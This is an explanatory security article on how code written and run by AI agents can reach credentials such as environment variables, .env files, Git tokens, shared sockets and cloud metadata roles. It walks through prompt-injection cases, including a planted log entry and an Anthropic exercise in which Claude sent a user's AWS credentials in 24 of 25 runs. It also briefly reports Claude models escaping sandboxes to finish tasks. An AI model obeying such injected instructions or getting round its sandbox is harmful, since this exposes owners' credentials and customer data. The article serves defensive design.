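# Credential proximity in agent sandboxes: what an agent can reach when it runs code it has just written

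## Agents that run their own code, and the credentials around them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. Many agents now have a tool that runs programs, so the model can write a script and get its output within seconds. The machine that runs the script often also holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent's owner uses to access other services. Credential proximity is a descriptive label for how directly the model's code can reach those credentials, and it has no standard scale. Proximity matters because the code often runs before anyone has read it, and because text from strangers can influence what the model writes.

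### How an agent comes to run code

A language model only produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when a model "uses a tool", it proposes a tool call but cannot execute it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model over the network. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, and the model returns a call to a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The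 loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The harness has to authenticate to the model's provider on every pass through this loop, so it always needs at least one credential of its own. Whatever a command prints goes into the model's next prompt, including text that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

A harness can ask a person for approval before it runs a command, but this is a weak check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Someone who approves a command such as "run the test script" also allows whatever the script does. A harness also does not confine the programs it starts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that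 isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

The pattern has spread well beyond programming because a model that can write a short program or query can handle many cases that the developer of a fixed tool didn't foresee. Xu and colleagues add that pasting a whole spreadsheet into a prompt is expensive and hard for the model to navigate, so they suggest putting the data in a database and letting the model fetch the rows it needs. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), a post from the cloud hosting company Vercel, gives the example of a customer support agent that looks up accounts by writing and running SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that lets OpenAI employees in finance and sales ask questions in ordinary English, which the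 agent answers by running SQL over a platform of 70,000 datasets. Claude.ai, which most people know as a chat window, also writes and runs code on Anthropic's servers.

### Four parts that deserve different trust

Ubl and Arora divide such a system into four parts: the agent, its secrets, the code it generates and the filesystem. Vercel sells sandboxes (environments that restrict the files, processes and network available to the code inside them), and the post recommends an architecture that Vercel's products support. But the division is useful with any vendor's products.

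An agent consists of a harness and a model. Developers write, test and release the harness like any other backend service, and can trust it like one. They should trust the model's choices less, because the model makes mistakes and the text it processes can steer it. Ubl and Arora conclude that the model should receive only the information it needs. For instance, it can request a database query without seeing the database password.

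Secrets do nothing by themselves. What matters is which of the other parts has a path to them.

Generated code deserves the least trust. It can do anything the programming language and the operating system allow, and so can anything it installs or starts, such as a downloaded package by an author the user doesn't know. The harness can refuse to act on a bad suggestion from the model, but a running program opens files and network connections directly, without giving the harness another chance to refuse.

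The filesystem stands for the whole environment, whether a laptop, a virtual machine or a cluster of servers. The agent needs access to some of it to do its work, but the owner has reason to keep the agent away from the rest.

These differences in trust affect what each part can reach only if the parts run in separate security contexts. A security context is a set of processes that share the same access. Operating systems mostly decide access by the account a program runs under, not by who wrote it, so a generated script that the harness starts in the usual way can open any file the harness can. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, borrows the term "ambient authority" for this: a skill running in the user's own environment inherits all the privileges of its host process, though nobody granted it a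 particular credential. Ubl and Arora write that most teams run all four parts in one security context because the default tools work that way. They give no figures for "most", but programs on a developer's laptop do normally run under one account.

The remedy is a security boundary, which Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely defines as a separation between components with different levels of trust. A credential separated from the agent by such a boundary stays protected when something goes wrong on the agent's side.

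### Why the model's choices are open to outsiders

In a prompt injection, an agent reads material that contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. SQL injection is an older attack in which a stranger types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop it completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

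Training does lower the odds that an attack succeeds. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is the better guide wherever an attacker can easily keep trying. David C advises designers to work out the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. When one of those tools runs arbitrary code, the worst case depends largely on which credentials that code can reach.

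### An agent that reads logs, and its four credentials

An online shop might use an agent to investigate faults. When an engineer asks why payments are failing, the agent reads the server logs and queries the orders database to find the affected customers. It then writes a fix and opens a pull request on GitHub, the code-hosting service, so that a colleague can review the proposed change and merge it. The agent needs four credentials to do this job.

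| Credential | What the agent needs it for | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Calling the model on each pass of the loop | Run up usage on the shop's account |
| GitHub token | Uploading the fix and opening the pull request | Read or change whatever repositories the token covers |
| Database password | Querying the orders | Read customers' records, and alter them if the account can write |
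| Cloud execution role | Fetching the logs from cloud storage | Anything the role permits in the shop's cloud account |

The API key and the GitHub token are bearer tokens. As defined in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a bearer token can be used by anyone who has it, in any way that any other holder can, without cryptographic proof of identity. The database password works in much the same way for anyone who can reach the database over the network.

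The execution role, by contrast, is an identity that the shop attaches to a machine, and nobody has to store a password for it. Software on the machine gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, which it reaches at a local network address. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its programming libraries do this automatically, so a generated script can act under the role without any setup. Until the credentials expire, they also work from outside the machine for anyone who supplies the access key, the secret key and the session token.

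Anyone who can make the shop's server record an error, perhaps by requesting an odd web address, can put text in front of the model through the logs. Ubl and Arora show a log containing a planted comment, worded as a notice that the billing service has moved and that someone should check the connection. If the model writes a script for this "check" and the harness runs it, the script sends an SSH key (a key for logging in to remote machines) and a file of cloud credentials to an outside server. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the operating system, the cloud or the database.

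### Three degrees of proximity

How much such a script can take depends on its access to each credential. A credential is "readable" if the script can read it, "usable" if the script can use it but not read it, and "out of reach" if the script can do neither.

The shop's database password could be readable, usable or out of reach. If the agent writes a Python script that connects to the database itself, the script needs the password, so the password is readable. If the model writes only the SQL and the harness submits it, the query never contains the password but runs with all the permissions it grants, so the password is usable. If the developer replaces free-form SQL with a fixed tool that looks up one order by its number, and keeps the password on another machine, generated code has no path to the database and the password is out of reach.

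A readable credential can be copied and used elsewhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the last stage of a credential leak, in which an attacker can replay a long-lived bearer token outside the original agent, session and company. Shutting the agent down does not end the exposure, and OpenAI's enterprise guide instructs incident responders to treat stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate operations. A stolen database password can still work years later if nobody changes it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* documentation notes that even a secret from a secrets manager is exposed to generated code as soon as someone injects it into the code's environment.

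Code can use a credential without holding it if another program keeps the credential and acts on the code's behalf. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) sets out such an arrangement for SSH as an internet standard. A small program, also called an agent, holds the private key. Other software sends it data, and it returns a signature. A remote machine can therefore use the key to log in somewhere else without receiving the key itself. The owner can set the key-holding program to delete the key after a given number of seconds, or to ask for confirmation before each signature.

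The shop could treat its GitHub token similarly, with a service outside the sandbox (a credential broker) that adds the token to requests bound for GitHub. A malicious script could still change code or open misleading pull requests while the agent runs, but it couldn't steal the token, and its access would end when the broker stopped serving it. Some damage, such as deleted records, could outlast that access. If the token permits its holder to create new keys, however, the script could create one that it can read and keep using it after the broker stops serving it.

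Kenney and colleagues, of the software company Corvic AI, checked for these differences from inside their own product's sandbox. Code containing no credential made a request to GitHub and got an authenticated reply, while searches of 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations found no secret. Requests to two cloud metadata services timed out, so the code could not reach a cloud role during the test. Sixteen probes by a vendor of its own product are weak evidence of security, but the method is good because any owner can run similar checks.

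The degree of proximity doesn't determine how much a credential permits or what the model can do through its tools. In its documentation, OpenAI accepts that generated code can read one key in the sandbox, because that key can only connect an environment to the service, and tells developers to keep the more powerful application key elsewhere. A fixed lookup tool keeps the database password away from generated code, but an injected instruction could still make the model look up the wrong customer's order. Kenney and colleagues make the same point about destructive operations, which an agent can trigger without holding any secret.

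### Staying inside the sandbox

Discussions of sandboxes tend to focus on escape, where code breaks out and reaches the host machine. Containers, a common way to package and isolate software, share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, notes that a single kernel flaw is enough for escape. It suggests either gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the code and the real one, or Kata Containers, which run each workload in its own small virtual machine.

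Neither affects a secret that the owner has placed inside. Suppose the shop runs its agent in a flawless virtual machine and gives it the GitHub token as an environment variable. A generated script can read the token without trying to escape the virtual machine, and if the machine has open internet access, the script can send the token anywhere. Anthropic had a similar incident with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, though it involved files rather than credentials. The files left through a network address that the sandbox allowed, and by Anthropic's account the sandbox worked perfectly.

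NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing lists kernel isolation and keeping secrets away from the agent as separate measures. The sample configuration in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses an isolated kernel and also removes the access token for the workload's Kubernetes service account.

Anthropic argues that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected workaround. This protection lasts only as long as the sandbox holds, and Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape one to finish a task. If the shop ran its harness on the same host as the sandbox, an escape could let the script read the model API key, which was previously out of reach.

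## Where credentials lie within reach of generated code

If the shop sets up its agent in the usual way, with the harness, the project and the generated code on one cloud machine under one user account, that code can read all four of the shop's credentials, each from a different place.

| Credential | Usual place | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | An environment variable of the harness | A developer puts it in the settings that start the harness |
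| GitHub token | The Git configuration in the project folder | Git saves it as part of the repository's address |
| Database password | A .env file in the project folder | A developer writes it there so that the shop's software can connect |
| Cloud execution role | The metadata service | The shop attaches the role to the machine, and AWS supplies temporary credentials on request |

LlamaIndex's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Tools*, a guide to connecting agents to an AWS sandbox, says AWS credentials can come from a file in the home directory, environment variables or a role. A developer's machine may well have all three, and removing the credentials from one leaves them in the others.

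### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named piece of text that the operating system gives a program when the program starts. Developers put secrets in these variables to keep the secrets out of the source code and to run the same program with one password in testing and another in production.

On Linux, a child process (one that another process starts) inherits a copy of its parent's environment, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. The shop's harness starts a shell, the shell starts a Python script, the script starts a package installer, and the installer runs code written by the package's author. Each step passes on the model API key by default, although only the harness needs it.

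Each process has its own copy of its environment variables, so the harness can read the key at startup and then delete the variable to keep later child processes from inheriting it. A script could still find the key, however, because Linux also presents each process's starting environment as a file. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* notes that this file does not reflect changes the process makes afterwards. The kernel restricts who can read the file, but a program running under the same account normally can.

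Keeping the key out of a command's reach takes two steps. The harness has to pass each command only a short list of permitted environment variables, and some coding agents have a setting for this. It also has to run the command under another account, or in a container or virtual machine, so that the command cannot inspect the harness.

Neither step helps if the application runs generated code inside its own process, for example with JavaScript's `eval`, which executes text as code. There is no child process to start with a clean environment, and the secret may already be in the memory that the code shares. Kapoor (2026) points out in *Introducing Run SDK* that such code gets the same access as the application, including its secrets and internal services. Vercel's Run SDK runs the code in a separate interpreter and gives it named functions, such as one that lists a customer's orders, while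 the database client and its password stay in the application.

### Files in the home directory

Command-line tools save credentials so that users don't have to log in each time. AWS's tool can store access keys in a file in the home directory, where SSH also stores private keys and several package managers store tokens. These files usually have permissions that let only their owner open them, which protects them from other people with accounts on the machine. Generated code runs under the owner's account, so it can open them too.

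Coding agents now issue many commands under the user's account. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports four weeks of data that the security company BeyondTrust gathered from its customers' computers. The agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt, and the operating system attributed most of this activity to the user. These figures count requests, so some of the commands may never have run. File permissions cannot distinguish a command that an agent runs under the user's account from one the developer typed.

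File permissions can offer even less protection on a platform built for agents. AWS's service for running agents, AgentCore, has a Runtime component that hosts them in small virtual machines. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that the Runtime's persistent file systems store permissions but don't enforce them, because the agent is the only user of its machine, so marking a credentials file there as private has no effect.

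The reliable remedy is to run generated code under a separate account, in a container or on another machine, so that it cannot open the developer's home directory. Some agents can also hide chosen files from the commands they run. Deleting the credential file works only until the next login, when the tool writes it again, and a deleted key stays valid until someone revokes it.

### The project folder

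Even if a container's home directory is empty, the agent still needs the project files. Developers usually mount the project folder from the host, so everything in it appears inside the container.

A mounted project directory often includes a .env file, a plain list of variables that the project's software loads when it starts. Developers tell Git to ignore this file so that they don't publish it by accident, but Git's ignore list doesn't apply to a mount, so the file is mounted with the rest of the directory. Developers may overlook this if they have come to think of the file as separate from the project.

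Mounting the folder as read-only doesn't help either, since a script only needs to read a password to copy it. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and recommends excluding or cleaning the files that hold them, or copying in only the source files the agent needs. This would remove the shop's database password from the sandbox, but any test that connects to the real database would stop working. A test database with made-up customers and its own password would solve that.

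Credentials in a project folder can also be exposed when a tool uploads the folder. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) disclosed a flaw in a plugin for AWS Security Agent, a code review service. The plugin did not verify who owned the storage location for a scanned project's archive, so a remote attacker might have obtained the archive, including any credentials and infrastructure state in it. Infrastructure state is a record that deployment tools keep of the servers and databases they have created, and it sometimes includes passwords for them. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0.

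### Tokens in Git's configuration

The shop's GitHub token is also in the project folder, in a configuration file inside the hidden .git folder. A developer or setup script can authenticate when copying a private repository to a machine by including the token in the repository's web address. Git saves the whole address in that file so that later uploads and downloads work without a login. Automated setups are prone to this because nobody is present to type a password.

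Any code that can read the project can then read the token, and cleaning up the .env file doesn't remove it. Saving the address without the token and authenticating another way avoids this. An agent that only has to read the current source can work from a copy without the .git folder. The shop's agent has to upload its fix, so it needs access to GitHub. For this, Anthropic's guide suggests a Git service outside the sandbox that adds the authentication.

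Git history can also contain secrets. If someone committed a password and later removed it, the password is still in the .git folder. Rewriting the history can remove it from one copy of the repository, but other people may have their own copies, so the owner should also change the password.

### Sockets and login helpers shared from the host

A container that holds no secrets may still be connected to a program that does. On Linux and macOS, programs on the same machine can exchange messages through a Unix socket, which looks like a file. If a developer mounts a socket from the host into a container, code in the container can exchange messages with the program at the other end.

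For convenience, developers share the socket of the program that holds their SSH keys, so that Git in the container can log in with the developer's key. Code in the container can then use the key but not read it. A Git credential helper, by contrast, looks up a saved password or token and gives it to Git, and it will generally do the same for any other program that makes the same request. Sharing a helper with the container therefore makes the credential readable there, even though no file in the container contains it.

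Some setups share the socket that controls Docker, the most common container software, so that code in one container can start others. Docker's background service normally has full administrative rights on the host, so a program that can send it commands can start a container with access to the host's files. The program can then read the developer's home directory, even if the developer left it out of the sandbox.

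A socket can also reduce exposure. Anthropic describes a container with no network connection, whose only way out is the socket of a proxy on the host. The proxy can restrict destinations and add credentials to requests itself. The danger of a shared socket depends on what the program behind it will do for any caller, and the remedy is to share a socket only if those actions are acceptable. For the SSH program, that could mean giving it one key made for the agent instead of all the keys the developer uses.

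### The key that connects the sandbox

Some sandboxes need a credential before they can do anything. In OpenAI's design, a program called the executor runs inside the environment, connects to OpenAI's service and carries out the agent's commands. The executor takes its key from an environment variable that generated code can also read. The key can only connect environments, and the owner cannot remove it without cutting the connection. OpenAI tells developers not to put keys in source code, logs or images. An image is the template for new sandboxes, so a key in it would appear in every sandbox made from it.

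AgentCore Runtime has a comparable internal component, a small server in each virtual machine that manages the session. AWS warns that code that reaches this server could disrupt the session or open a shell in it, but says it could not affect other sessions. In both designs, the vendor assumes that generated code may reach the connecting component and limits the harm that would follow.

### Cloud roles and the metadata service

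The shop's fourth credential, a cloud role, isn't stored in the environment, the home directory or the project folder, so emptying them doesn't remove it. In AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, for example, which is made for running generated code, whoever creates an interpreter can choose an execution role for it. AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* lists this choice on the same short form as the tool's name and network settings. AgentCore then takes on the role and delivers temporary credentials to a metadata service in the interpreter's virtual machine.

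AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that any code or actor running inside the machine can get credentials from the metadata service. This is true in every network mode, because the service is local to the machine and blocking internet access doesn't stop a script from reaching it.

The service also doesn't distinguish between callers, so a script the model has just written gets the same credentials as the developer's reviewed program when it sends the same request. A child process doesn't need to inherit credentials from its parent, because it can request them itself.

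Even strong isolation of the machine leaves credentials within the code's reach. AWS gives each session its own virtual machine, with separate processing, memory and files, and destroys it when the session ends. This protects other customers and AWS's own systems from whatever happens inside. But AWS also delivers the role's credentials into the machine for the code to use, and destroying the machine doesn't delete copies already sent elsewhere.

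Researchers at the cloud security company Sonrai Security obtained a role's credentials from inside a Code Interpreter in its restricted network mode and reported this to AWS. According to Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving roles suitable permissions. AWS then published the documentation page that contains the warning. Because AWS considers this access normal, customers have little reason to wait for a patch.

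They can leave out the role. AWS's reference page for creating an interpreter from a program, *create_code_interpreter*, marks the name as required but not the role. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* confirms that an interpreter without a role has no credentials to expose, and the same is true of AgentCore's browser tool. Much generated code doesn't need a role. If the shop's harness fetches the logs and passes them to the interpreter as files, a script can search them without any access to AWS.

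AgentCore Runtime and Harness (AWS's ready-made agent loop) require a role, and any command that runs in their machines can obtain that role's credentials. AWS says a Runtime role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The Runtime's settings cannot reduce them for a single call, though an agent can separately request narrower credentials. If the role has the permissions needed for the agent's most demanding job, a script written for a trivial task can use them too.

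#### Several agents on one machine

Generated code can sometimes reach other agents' credentials too. AgentCore can also run agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account, an option AWS calls Instances, and several agents may share one machine. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* says that any code on the machine can read every agent's role credentials. Putting each agent in its own container doesn't prevent this, because AWS does not treat containers there as a security boundary.

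If the shop ran its log-reading agent in the same session as one that issues refunds, a planted log entry could lead the log-reading agent to write a script that runs with the refund agent's role. AWS advises keeping agents that need different permissions in separate sessions, each of which has its own machine.

#### Restrictions on the metadata service

Cloud providers have added protections to metadata services, but mostly against a different attack, in which an outsider exploits a flaw in a web application to choose an address for it to fetch. If the outsider chooses the metadata service's address, the application may return the role's credentials. Newer versions of the service therefore require the caller to obtain a session token with one type of request and present it in the next, which an outsider who controls only the address usually can't do.

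In April, Hadad (2026) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that AgentCore Runtime had not enforced these tokens until AWS fixed it. A setting in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* now makes a Runtime accept only the newer kind of request. This helps protect against web flaws but doesn't stop generated code, which can make both requests just as AWS's own libraries do.

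Amazon's EC2 virtual machines also have a setting that limits how many network steps a reply from the metadata service can travel. A container usually adds one step. On machines that start from Amazon Linux 2023, the default limit is two, which AWS's *IMDSv2* says is meant to support containers. This default lets generated code in a container obtain the role's credentials, though the team running it may assume the container prevents that. Lowering the limit to one generally blocks this access, unless the container shares the host's network.

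The owner can also turn the service off. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* states that no code on the machine can then reach it. The harness would lose access too, so a team that uses the role to fetch logs would have to fetch them on another machine.

### The AgentCore SDK flaws of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in the AgentCore software development kit (SDK) for Python, the library developers use to control AgentCore from their own programs. Both were in a function that installs Python packages in a Code Interpreter. The function did not check package names strictly enough, so someone who could influence a name could make the interpreter run commands of their choice. BeyondTrust's researchers used this to read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's role.

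Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, lists three conditions for that exposure:

- input that an attacker could influence had to reach the installation function;
- the application had to use a vulnerable version of the SDK;
- the customer had to have created a custom Code Interpreter with an execution role.

The input could be a package name typed by a user, a list of required packages in an untrusted repository, or other material the agent had read. BeyondTrust never got out of the virtual machine, which runs on AWS's Firecracker software. "We didn't need to break into anything," the researcher Sergio Garcia said, according to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026).

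| Flaw | Affected SDK versions | Fixed in | AWS bulletin | Severity (CVSS 3.1 / 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12530 | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | 1.6.1 | 17 June 2026 | 7.3 / 8.4 |
| CVE-2026-16796 | All before 1.18.1 | 1.18.1 | 23 July 2026 | 7.3 / 8.4 |

The second flaw existed because the first repair was incomplete. Smith dates version 1.6.1 to April and version 1.18.1 to July, so a team that upgraded as soon as AWS published its June bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), was still vulnerable. For customers who cannot upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated input to the function, which is what an agent does when it picks its own packages.

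CVSS is a standard scale for the severity of software flaws that runs from 0 to 10, and both scores count as high. But neither includes what a thief could do elsewhere with the role, which is what matters most here. That could range from nothing to reading every order in the shop's cloud storage. NIST's *CVE-2026-16796 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that AWS based its score of 8.4 on a high possible loss of confidentiality and integrity in the vulnerable system and no effect on other systems.

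The flaws let outsiders reach the role in applications where they could influence a package name but not submit a program. Anyone who could already submit programs to the interpreter gained nothing, because their code could reach the role through the metadata service, as it still can in version 1.18.1. Of the three conditions, only removing the third also protects against the next flaw of this type, and BeyondTrust recommends leaving out the role wherever code needs no access to AWS.

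### Why instructions to the model do not move a credential

Changing an agent's instructions does not put credentials out of reach of the code it generates. If a developer at the shop deleted the database password from the agent's standing instructions and added a rule never to open the .env file, the password would still be in the file.

Even if the model follows the rule, the password could still end up in a running program. Suppose the model writes a fix and runs the project's tests. The shop's software loads the .env file when it starts, as its developers intended, so the password is now in the memory of a process that also contains the model's new code and every package the project uses. A script can also get the full list of environment variables, including their values, from the operating system, and error reports sometimes print that list without anyone requesting it.

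The rule also applies only to the model. A downloaded package never receives the prompt, and a prompt injection may cause the model to break the rule. Some routes to a credential don't involve the model. BeyondTrust found that a single permission in an AWS account lets its holder run commands with full administrative rights inside a Runtime's virtual machine. These commands bypass the model and the agent's safety checks, but the metadata service still supplies the role's credentials.

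Taking a secret out of the prompt still helps, because it keeps the secret out of the conversation that the harness stores and sends to the model's provider. Whether a script can read the secret depends on the process and machine the script runs in and the files available there.

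## How credentials within reach are stolen, leaked or misused

When generated code can reach a credential, the owner may lose control of it in several ways. Someone may trick the agent into handing it over, the agent may install hostile code, a program may print the credential where others can read it, or the agent may decide to use a credential that nobody meant it to have.

### The five stages of a leak

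Kenney and colleagues divide credential exposure in agent systems into five stages. The shop's database password could pass through all of them.

| Stage | What happens | How it could happen at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a prompt, source file, tool definition or configuration | An engineer pastes the password into the chat so that the agent can test a query |
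| Propagation | Software copies the secret to other places | The harness saves the conversation, and the model writes the password into a script |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or a model's mistake leads to disclosure or misuse | A planted log entry asks for the connection settings |
| Execution | Someone uses the access that the credential gives | An outsider reads customers' orders |
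| Persistence | The credential keeps working outside the original agent and session | The password still opens the database a year later |

Credentials spread more widely in an agent system than in a conventional program, which can confine a password to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. An agent system also has a conversation history, tool-call logs, error messages that go back to the model and often a memory that later sessions can search. A password pasted once into a chat can end up in all of these, and most of them are designed to store text and make it easy to find. Deleting the original message does not delete the copies.

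The stages need different remedies. Good design can rule out introduction and propagation by keeping reusable secrets out of the conversation and the sandbox, so there is nothing there to copy. It can't rule out execution in the same way, because code can misuse a credential without holding it. Persistence depends on how long a credential stays valid and whether its owner revokes it.

Kenney and colleagues did not measure how often leaks follow this path, and some leaks skip part of it. For example, a malicious package can read a password file and send it away without the password reaching the model.

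Owners are often slow to revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, rechecked a set of credentials that had leaked in public code and were valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

One leaked key can also give attackers access to other credentials. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many model providers, still worked because nobody had revoked it. Attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and take over a release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes a program. They then published a package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, that installed a backdoor and stole more credentials, each of which could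 be used to repeat the attack.

### Injected and deceptive instructions

An attacker can steal a credential by asking the agent for it. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like a colleague's request for help, and most of the prompt read like routine setup steps. One step asked Claude to read the user's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

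This attack differs from a comment planted in a log because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's defences in the model depend largely on whether an action matches what the user intended, so a request the user typed or pasted doesn't look suspicious. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Approval requests probably wouldn't have helped much, since the person answering them had already agreed to the task.

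Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the environment work reliably in this situation. Either the credentials file must be out of the agent's reach, or the network must block the outgoing request regardless of its purpose. The company gives the same reason for not relying on the model in general, which is that training and classifiers (programs that look for suspicious behaviour) affect how an agent tends to act but don't limit what it can do.

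The test used a single prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. But it does show that a good benchmark score may reveal little about how a model handles a different kind of attack. Claude Opus 4.7's good results on Gray Swan's benchmark were for prompt injection, and a model can be good at resisting instructions planted in text it reads while still obeying a user whom an attacker has fooled.

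Attackers can also put instructions in material that the agent fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a connector, which links an agent to an outside service such as GitHub. The connector may pass every malware check and still load a README file with planted instructions into the conversation. A review of the connector's code doesn't cover the text it will fetch later. If the agent then sends data out using its own legitimate access, the log shows a successful, authorised request, so an investigator has very little to find.

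Planted text can outlast the session in which the agent read it. Many agents now keep memory files, standing project instructions and the state of long-running tasks, and reload them each time they start. If a planted instruction gets into any of these, the agent reloads it in every new session, even if the original web page or log entry is gone.

Discussing an attack can spread it too. When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt from the February exercise on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

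### Hostile packages and skills

An attacker can steal credentials without influencing the model if the agent or its user installs the attacker's code. Installed code inherits the account and environment of the program that installs it, just as a generated script does. Many packages include a script that runs during installation, so a malicious package can steal the agent's credentials before anyone uses it.

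#### What one attack collected

In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025, attackers compromised packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. When someone installed one of these packages, it searched the machine for environment files and other secrets. GitGuardian reports that the malware then sent the stolen credentials to GitHub repositories it had created with stolen tokens.

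GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 compromised machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked when it checked. The working ones included 1,071 GitHub tokens, which could let a thief change other people's software. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred.

GitGuardian also found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build output and tool caches, so removing it from one file before starting an agent may achieve little.

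Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and test software automatically, rather than personal computers. These servers often need credentials for publishing software, and several people's projects may depend on them.

These figures do not show how many of the installations agents started, but generated code on the same machines could have read the same files. GitGuardian thinks its counts are low because the malware did not search code editors' caches or the folders where agents keep their memories.

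#### Attacks in 2026

Similar attacks continued through 2026. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes one that affected 639 versions of 323 packages, including a charting component with more than a million downloads a week. The malware looked for GitHub tokens, AWS keys and Kubernetes settings by name. Cancelling an installation didn't help if the package's script had already run. In August, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traced malware in hundreds of packages to one compromised GitHub account.

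Attackers have also targeted software for building agents. In September they compromised the npm and PyPI packages of MemOS, which gives agents long-term memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, found that the infected packages sent developers' secrets to the attackers. In November attackers hijacked the PyPI package of Microsoft's Agent Framework. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that they published two malicious versions within about half an hour.

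An agent that installs the newest version of each package is more exposed to such attacks than a team that pins package versions and updates them after a delay. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is itself malicious, so it still matters which credentials the installer can reach.

#### Skills and project settings

An agent reads a skill's description into the conversation and runs its scripts when the task seems to call for them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* contrasts this with tools run by a separate server, where each call passes through an authorisation layer. Skills often run on the user's own machine without such a layer.

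The study found 83 deliberately malicious skills among 17,022 from an online marketplace. One offered to fetch weather forecasts, but its script also read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. Neither a person nor a model that read only the description would have had reason to suspect this.

Scanning the code isn't enough either, because in 16 of the 520 skills that exposed credentials for any reason, the problem lay entirely in the written instructions. Removing a bad skill by name may also leave many copies behind. The researchers found one malicious payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

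A project's settings can also contain commands, such as Claude Code's hooks, which run automatically at certain points. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before the user had answered "Do you trust this folder?" In the simplest case, a developer who only wanted to review someone's proposed change could start Claude Code in the project folder and trigger a hook that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs such settings.

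### Leaks through ordinary output

Most of the careless leaks in the skills study came from programs that printed secrets. Developers commonly print values while debugging, and on their own machines the output scrolls away in a terminal window. When an agent runs the program, the printed secret becomes part of the conversation, where any later instruction could lead the model to repeat it.

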